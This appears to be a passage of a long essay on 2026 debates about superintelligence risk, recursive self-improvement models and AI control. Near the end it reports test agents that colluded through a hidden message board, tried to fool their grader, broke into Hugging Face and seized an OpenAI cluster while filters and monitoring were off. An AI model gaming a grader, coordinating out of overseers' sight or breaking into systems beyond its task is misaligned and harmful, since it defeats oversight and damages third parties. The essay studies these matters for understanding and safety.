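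If every line had even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, LeCun's formula would give the whole proof about one chance in 36 million of being right. The formula fails because it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Lean flags invalid steps, so a model working with it can try again. LeCun's argument still has force when nobody can quickly tell that a step was wrong, as in a business strategy or a long medical treatment.

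Marcus (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, where he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which amazed people but did not lead to much else.

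The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software. The proof was also one of many AI successes in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of further results in October. They argue that a proof nobody can understand is not really a proof, because a proof should give people insight. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 60,000 pages long. (Marcus repeated a figure of 250,000, which Alpöge later said was a joke.) De Toffoli and Duede have a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians gain, but it should not comfort anyone worried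 about superintelligence, because a program that breaks into a bank works whether or not anyone understands it.

Yudkowsky accepts that checking was essential but draws the opposite conclusion. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He also points out that a week earlier forecasters had expected the proof in 2035. LeCun had narrowed his claim before the proof appeared. In Seoul in October, he said that AI mostly replays what people already know "except in mathematics and software development", according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That is a large exception, because building AI is mostly mathematics and software. It therefore matters more how much of AI research a machine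 can test automatically than whether language models understand tables.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects Hinton's route to superintelligence. In an interview for *Libération* (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he summarises it as follows: scientists have worked out how the brain learns, they can reproduce this in silicon, they can make any number of copies, and the copies can pool what they learn, so intelligence grows exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He has good reason to doubt the first, since scientists are far from understanding the brain, and the last, since pooling does not imply exponential growth. But anyone with enough chips can copy a trained model, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without a finished theory of the brain.

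Even if LeCun is right about language models, the danger would mainly come later, because he expects machines to surpass people one day. His confidence about that day rests on a separate argument. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that evolution gave people a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce one by itself. Russell answers that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off even without such a drive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun would build limits into the system's objectives, so that it could not choose a plan that broke them.

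LeCun's preferred design may strengthen the case for worry. Amodei doubts that today's models resemble the agent in the off-switch example, which works out the consequences of each option and picks the best. LeCun's design resembles that agent much more closely because it uses a world model to plan towards an objective. It would be safe only if his limits covered every harmful plan, and writing such limits is the problem that Wiener described in 1960.

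Marcus disputes predictions of when superintelligence will arrive, but says little to suggest that it would be safe. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, and still thinks current AI cannot be trusted for many uses.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades and that people can and should stay in control of it. The term does not imply that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

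"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow process by which people change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

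Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption limits how quickly AI can change the economy. They also argue that a very capable system need not escape control, because capability, which is what a system can do, differs from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone will have a meaningful advantage outside a few tasks that depend on speed, such as chess.

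Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. AI systems become capable enough to gain power, and then they use that power against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into preventing the first step. For example, a bank could let an AI propose investments but not make them, even if the AI is brilliant at spotting them. The bank could also log what the AI does, limit its access to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when losses pass a threshold.

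Narayanan and Kapoor also think that businesses will want controls on AI, because unreliable AI loses money. A business would not give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. In the self-driving car industry, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and left the business. If so, the race between companies is a familiar problem that regulators can solve by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

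As tests of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to refute. If a chatbot raised more money for charity than a human fundraiser, they could reply that people often give to charity anyway.

The best reply from the people giving the warnings is that the most worrying systems can act before anyone adopts them. A hospital may take ten years to approve an AI model, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. A system that can break into other computers can use its capabilities to gain power without permission. And if an AI can recognise a test, as Christiano warns, its good behaviour in minor jobs may not predict its behaviour in important ones.

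In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. This is one of the clearest changes of mind among sceptics in 2026. They still think that recent incidents support their view, because the rogue agents were bad at hiding what they had done and people discovered them while they were far from causing serious harm. They are "cautiously optimistic" that methods of control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in and adopt them.

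LeCun and Jordan are more dismissive of the incidents. Jordan told *Libération* that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they do not think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. LeCun's remark is less reassuring than he intends, because a machine can cause harm by doing exactly what it was asked, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

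#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out a collision after more observations. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because research cannot settle what governments will decide.

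Since nobody knows which future is coming, they want policies that would help in many possible futures, an approach they call resilience. It includes fixing software flaws, screening orders for dangerous genetic material, and giving defenders good AI tools. They reject nonproliferation, which would restrict the most capable AI to a few organisations, because it concentrates power and leaves everybody dependent on those organisations never failing.

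If an attack has to get past four independent defences that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If each defence stopped 95%, successes would fall by a factor of 16, so modest improvements to ordinary defences help a lot. But if a more capable attacker can get past each defence 20% of the time instead of 10%, successes rise by the same factor. Even at the original rate, a swarm of agents that made a million attempts would succeed about 100 times. Real defences are also rarely independent, since one flaw in shared software can let an attacker past several at once.

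Resilience and nonproliferation can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available and admit that this might help release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. They do not think policymakers can simply compromise between the two approaches. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

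### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harm

Gebru and Bender became famous for a 2021 paper, written with two colleagues, in which they described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They also warned that such models absorb prejudice from their training data and use a lot of energy. Google forced Gebru out in a dispute over the paper, and she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

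Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the 2023 pause letter by arguing that AI is already doing harm, and that the harm comes from what people and companies do. They said companies take writers' and artists' work without paying, employ badly paid workers to label data, and sell systems that discriminate. They also objected that talk of "nonhuman minds" that might seize control makes the software sound responsible for the actions of the people who build and use it. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who fear superintelligence and people who promise it both exaggerate what AI can do.

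Aaronson (2026) mocked the parrot label in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If the label meant that language models could only recombine what people had already written, the proof refutes it, because nobody had written one to copy. Bender could still argue that the model attaches no meaning to its symbols, since Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether its author understands it. The proof also does not weaken what she and Gebru have written about prejudice, energy or labour.

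Other researchers also worry about distraction but don't rely on the parrot argument. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, said that vague ideas about extinction were "a smokescreen" for "mundane but much more urgent issues". He had taken part in a 2023 survey about extinction and regretted it. Katja Grace, who ran the survey, replied that different concerns "add together as an emphasis to be careful".

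Grace's reply has some experimental support. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

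These experiments are good evidence against the claim that fear of extinction makes the public forget discrimination. They cannot show whether the warnings divert limited resources such as research grants, newspaper space and parliamentary committee time. A legislator who spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for facial recognition, unless the subject draws attention that AI would not otherwise have received. Gebru's objection is plausible for these resources, but supporting it requires evidence about budgets and agendas, which is harder to collect than answers to a questionnaire.

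In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) conclude that policymakers should work on the harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about the future. When they asked researchers in summer 2024 for the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. But the question allowed only one main worry, so somebody who put lost jobs first might also have feared extinction. How common a worry is also doesn't determine how much a government should spend on it. For example, dams need inspectors even though few people would name a dam collapse as their greatest fear.

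Some people who care about AI's present harms also take the danger of superintelligence seriously. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect Amodei, Altman and Musk of self-serving reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Some critics also reject the sceptics' vocabulary. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal.

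Suleyman, who dismissed existential risk as a distraction in 2023, is the most prominent person to have abandoned this objection.

By itself, the distraction argument disputes only how high a priority the danger should be. A person could think that superintelligence might kill everyone and still believe that regulators should deal first with a court using a biased program today. Bender goes further and doubts that language models are a step towards superintelligence at all. Some measures would satisfy both sides. Making companies pay for any harm their AI systems caused, for example, would help someone whom a hiring program had wrongly rejected and give developers a reason to contain their agents.

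### What caution costs

Andreessen denies the danger most completely. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI is mathematics and code, that it is not alive and has no goals, and that it will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. He also asked those predicting disaster for a testable hypothesis. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* later that year, he wrote that slowing AI leads to deaths and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

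His claim about goals does not address the argument it is meant to answer, because that argument does not depend on a system being alive. Narayanan and Kapoor make a much better case for safety without denying that AI systems can pursue objectives.

Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who accepts Hinton's 10% estimate, that is less than a hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.05% should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe.

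This calculation leaves out future generations, who would add to the case for caution, and the possibility that a delay achieves nothing, which would support Andreessen. But it shows that even if delay kills people, as Amodei also believes, Andreessen's argument works only if the risk is very small or the delay would be useless.

Huang and LeCun both think the warnings themselves do harm. On a podcast in January 2026, Huang said that respected people had done a lot of damage with an end-of-the-world story, and that it was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings terrify the public and amount to "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who block an AI because they think it is dangerous are like medieval obscurantists.

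Frightened people may well make poor decisions, and Forlini mentions reports that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling. Investors seem less frightened. LeCun complains that the industry has put hundreds of billions of dollars into language models, and his new company raised more than $1 billion. Huang also has an obvious interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong.

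Recent forecasts of AI's capabilities have mostly been too cautious, which is relevant to the charge that the forecasts are speculative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

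Being good at forecasting AI capabilities doesn't make someone good at forecasting disaster. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so Andreessen has reason to distrust Hinton's 10% estimate. But a prediction that all will be well is no easier to test, and Hinton gives his number only to convey that the danger is real.

Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI while the United States slowed down. This is a serious worry only if the winner can control what it builds, so the argument does not show that the technology is safe.

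## Whether AI could improve itself too fast to manage

Narayanan concedes that his case for calm holds only as long as AI progress does not jump. The jump researchers discuss most would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability, known as an intelligence explosion.

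People who warn about superintelligence are concerned about speed because faster progress leaves less time to test models, pass laws and correct mistakes. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. If AI progressed ten times as fast, six months would bring five years' worth of progress at today's pace, and a developer would have far better models before such tests ended. A company or country six months behind the leader would trail by the same five years' worth of progress.

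People would also find it harder to notice when something had gone wrong. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to find faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successor, and if it also resisted correction, people might have only weeks to respond.

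AI could also speed up safety research. Conitzer welcomes some of this help but thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people ever did, and he doubts they could do it well without a clear idea of what they were trying to prevent.

### Good's argument today

Good wrote in 1965 that his ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In the modern version of his argument, the machine only has to do the jobs of a frontier developer's research staff, such as proposing experiments, writing the code, and interpreting the results. It does not have to surpass people at everything or rewrite its own code while it runs. The developer can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

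Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run AI copies that could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier developers employ. It assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all the computing power that now serves its customers.

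Most discussion of a fast intelligence explosion concerns software, because a developer can put a better model to work almost immediately. AI could also help design better chips, but factories take years to build. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, after eight months to just over two years, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many AI systems doing research. Software improvements alone would take longer, because some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. By comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

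Good's argument is weakest where it says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something it needs. In farming and semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Similarly, each machine could design a better one but take longer to do it than the machine before.

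### When improvement speeds up and when it fizzles out

A simple growth model captures the disagreement:

dA/dt = cA^(1+k)

Here *A* is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *c* sets the initial pace. The important number is *k*, the gain from having more capable AI researchers minus the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A* to the power *k*. Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^k, and the next doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long.

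Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *k* | Length of each doubling | Time to 32 times the capability | Time to about 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 46 months | 70 months |
| 0 | Same as the last | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 81 months | 242 months |

If *k* is 0.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 93 months (12 divided by 1 − 0.8706). Capability in the model then becomes infinite, which is impossible in reality, so the model must stop being accurate before then. If *k* is −0.2, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes about three and a half years.

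The three cases look very similar at first, with capability reaching four times its starting level after 22, 24 or 26 months. Anyone measuring real AI systems could easily miss that difference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives another reason why an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. People who disagree about an explosion make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the dispute.

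### A year of progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues put real numbers into this model. Their paper came out in September 2026 and has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Its best-known claim is that a year's worth of AI progress at today's pace could eventually take about five weeks. The supplement to the paper gives the calculation:

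1. The clock starts once AI does all AI research, which it does not do yet.
2. Historical data from three areas of AI research give an average of 1.40 for the gain from extra researchers and 1.01 for the growing difficulty of ideas, so *k* is 0.39.
3. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. This is roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.
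5. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and a tenth of a year is about five weeks.

The calculation also assumes that *k* stays the same and that shortages of computing power and data never slow the research. It treats a doubling of software quality as a doubling of the research workforce, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable" when the improvement makes models more capable instead of cheaper to run.

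The length of the first doubling affects the date but not whether progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for software progress as a whole. These would change the 17 months to about 25 and 14 months, respectively.

The value of *k* matters much more. At 0.39, software has to become about 360 times better before progress is ten times as fast. If *k* is 0.2, it has to become 100,000 times better, which would take about 31 months even if the first doubling still took 4.5 months. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. *k* could also be negative. Chan and colleagues' 90% ranges for two of the three research areas include values at which progress would fizzle out.

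The estimate of *k* may be too high, because the historical data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. But the data mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so *k* could also be too low. The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, although replacing thousands of researchers with millions might speed it up immediately.

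The five-week figure is a good illustration of what a *k* of 0.39 would mean, but it is a poor forecast because it comes from very near the point where the model breaks down. If the calculation ran for another two months, capability would become infinite. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

### What would slow it down

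AI systems doing research would need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. If a million AI systems shared the chips that a thousand human researchers use now, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as each person has today.

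How serious this is depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in a large model. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might find ways to predict more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

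Training data could also run short, because the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers work around this shortage by having a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. The same method can work for much of AI research, but testing a theory about a disease requires waiting for laboratory results.

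*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that AI systems improved themselves more where they had a more reliable way of telling good results from bad, which supports the idea that checking matters most. Nearly all the papers studied systems that improve against a fixed standard. Very few studied systems that also change the standard, which is closer to open-ended self-improvement. The survey could not cover companies' unpublished work, which may be further ahead.

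Some steps in AI development take time however clever the researchers are. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement with a number similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If it is above 1, each improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the improvements can grow by at most half every six months, even with unlimited researchers. A developer could shorten the cycle by repeatedly updating one model instead of training a new one each time, but nobody knows how much shorter it can get.

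At least one of these limits would stop a runaway, because infinite progress in 93 months would require infinitely many experiments in that time. But the warnings do not depend on infinite progress. If the limits took effect only after eight doublings, AI would already be 256 times as capable by the model's measure, and people might have had very little time to prepare.

### How much AI research AI already does

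The most widely used measure of progress towards automated research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

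If that trend continued until mid-2028, the time horizon would be roughly 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues got a similar result from METR's earlier data, but they call such extrapolations tentative. Succeeding half the time is not enough for work that nobody checks, and many research problems lack a checkable answer.

Time horizons used to double about every seven months, so progress has sped up. AI may not have caused the acceleration, because developers have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. Burtsev shows that these can produce rapid progress even when the feedback from AI research is weak. Feedback can also become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone sees much acceleration.

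Anthropic's own figures are more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research department were doing about 3.1 working days of work for every human working day, according to 新浪网's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper.

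AI can write a large share of the code without making research much faster. Anthropic reported that its engineers produce eight times as many lines of code with AI, but said this probably does not make them eight times as productive. The 26% figure is more informative. If it measures researchers' time, and the automated work now takes them no time while the rest takes as long as before, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. With 90% automated, it would go 10 times as fast, and with 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so modest gains so far are only weak evidence that large gains won't follow.

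The last tasks in AI research may be hard to automate. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic sees choosing which problems to work on as the main bottleneck. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But AI has sometimes been better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, and it has produced better solutions than people to one AI safety problem.

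In a small test, Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried various changes with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, as expected with so little computing power. The test shows that AI can carry out the routine steps of building a model, but not that it can find the ideas needed to make a successor better than itself.

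### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, tried to estimate how strongly AI progress now feeds back into AI research. They measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

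By this estimate, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs. The estimate is compatible with the five-week calculation because that calculation starts from full automation, while the 9% is for a period when people still did most of the research. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not crossed the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. Outsiders don't know how much computing power recent models took to train, which makes it hard to measure how quickly algorithms are improving. No public data exist on how much computing power companies use to run AI that does research. The 9% has also been rising recently, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon even if the estimate was right when they made it.

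Crossing the threshold might lead only to what they call a growth spurt. If AI is good at improving one part of training and poor at improving another, the second part eventually limits overall progress. Some parts also have a limit to how much they can improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

The acceleration might also be limited to work that a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming. AI could then improve extremely quickly in those fields and still have little effect on most of the economy. But an AI can also check whether it has broken into a computer, so even this narrow acceleration might produce the agents that worry Amodei.

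The threshold also doesn't account for revenue. AI companies use their revenue to buy more chips, which help them build better models that bring in more revenue. This cycle is slower than improving software, but it could keep progress accelerating even if software feedback alone were too weak to do so.

Measuring each company separately could miss an acceleration across the industry. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each could truthfully report that its own research was below the threshold of 1 needed to sustain an acceleration, but their combined reproduction number would be 1.1.

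### What researchers inside and outside the companies think

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier developer, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

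The 80% figure can't be applied to AI researchers in general, because people who had already thought about the subject were much more likely to be interviewed. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through professional contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and most did not take part. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages.

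Most of the participants Severin Field interviewed were worried about speed itself. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 18 of them thought self-improvement would make other risks worse and leave less time to deal with them. One told Field, "It just speeds up other threat models."

Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would compound, including at least 11 of the 20 who ranked the risk so highly. People can reasonably worry about something that may not happen, especially if it would leave little time to respond. The most common reason for doubt was that AI might need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or "taste", the ability to recognise a promising idea. Developers can't easily train a model to have taste, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will turn out to matter.

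Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. The participants offered three explanations: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, employees have watched it exceed expectations, and companies have investors to impress. These could all be true, but only the second gives outsiders a reason to trust the insiders' judgement, and the interviews cannot show how much of the gap it explains.

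Some insiders have since given dates. Lermen (2026) reports that Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both men work for companies trying to automate AI research, so they know more than outsiders about its progress and have more reason to be optimistic. According to 董's Chinese report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton, who left the industry in 2023, wrote on 3 October 2026 that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon.

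If AI does begin to improve itself rapidly, the public may not find out straight away. Twenty of the people Field interviewed gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of advancing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Such a model could be worth more to its developer for doing research than as a product, and selling it would help competitors catch up. Others thought companies would need the revenue too much to withhold their best models.

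## What present AI systems show about control

A frontier developer can lose control of a model it has never released. In July 2026, most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and OpenAI took about a week to notice.

An AI can escape control only if it is able to get past its safeguards, it tries to, and the people in charge fail to stop it in time. Most tests measure only one of these conditions. If a model breaks out of a restricted test environment because a tester told it to, the result shows that it can escape and that it followed the instruction, but not what it would do without being told.

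### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The instructions said that agents would fail if they used any other route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into by the permitted route.

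Most of the public evidence about what the agents were thinking comes from two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

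From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent with a large budget gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

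The agents quickly worked out how to get the hidden strings by cheating. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check how they had got the strings, so they tried to fool it. On 11 July they found a way into Hugging Face in search of clues about how the grader worked, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand the grader and that stealing answers was secondary.

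The agents had misunderstood the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its string, so any of them could have received a perfect score by submitting the string it already had.

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. By then agents had also begun attacking OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led staff to investigate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training. In early July, agents caused an outage. The security staff who dealt with it wiped an earlier message board without understanding what it was, and testing resumed.

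#### Which safeguards were off

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks, because they would have hidden how well it could hack. It had also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its models when customers use them. OpenAI monitored the chains of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but not those of the agents in these tests.

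OpenAI later estimated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

### What the agents' behaviour is evidence of

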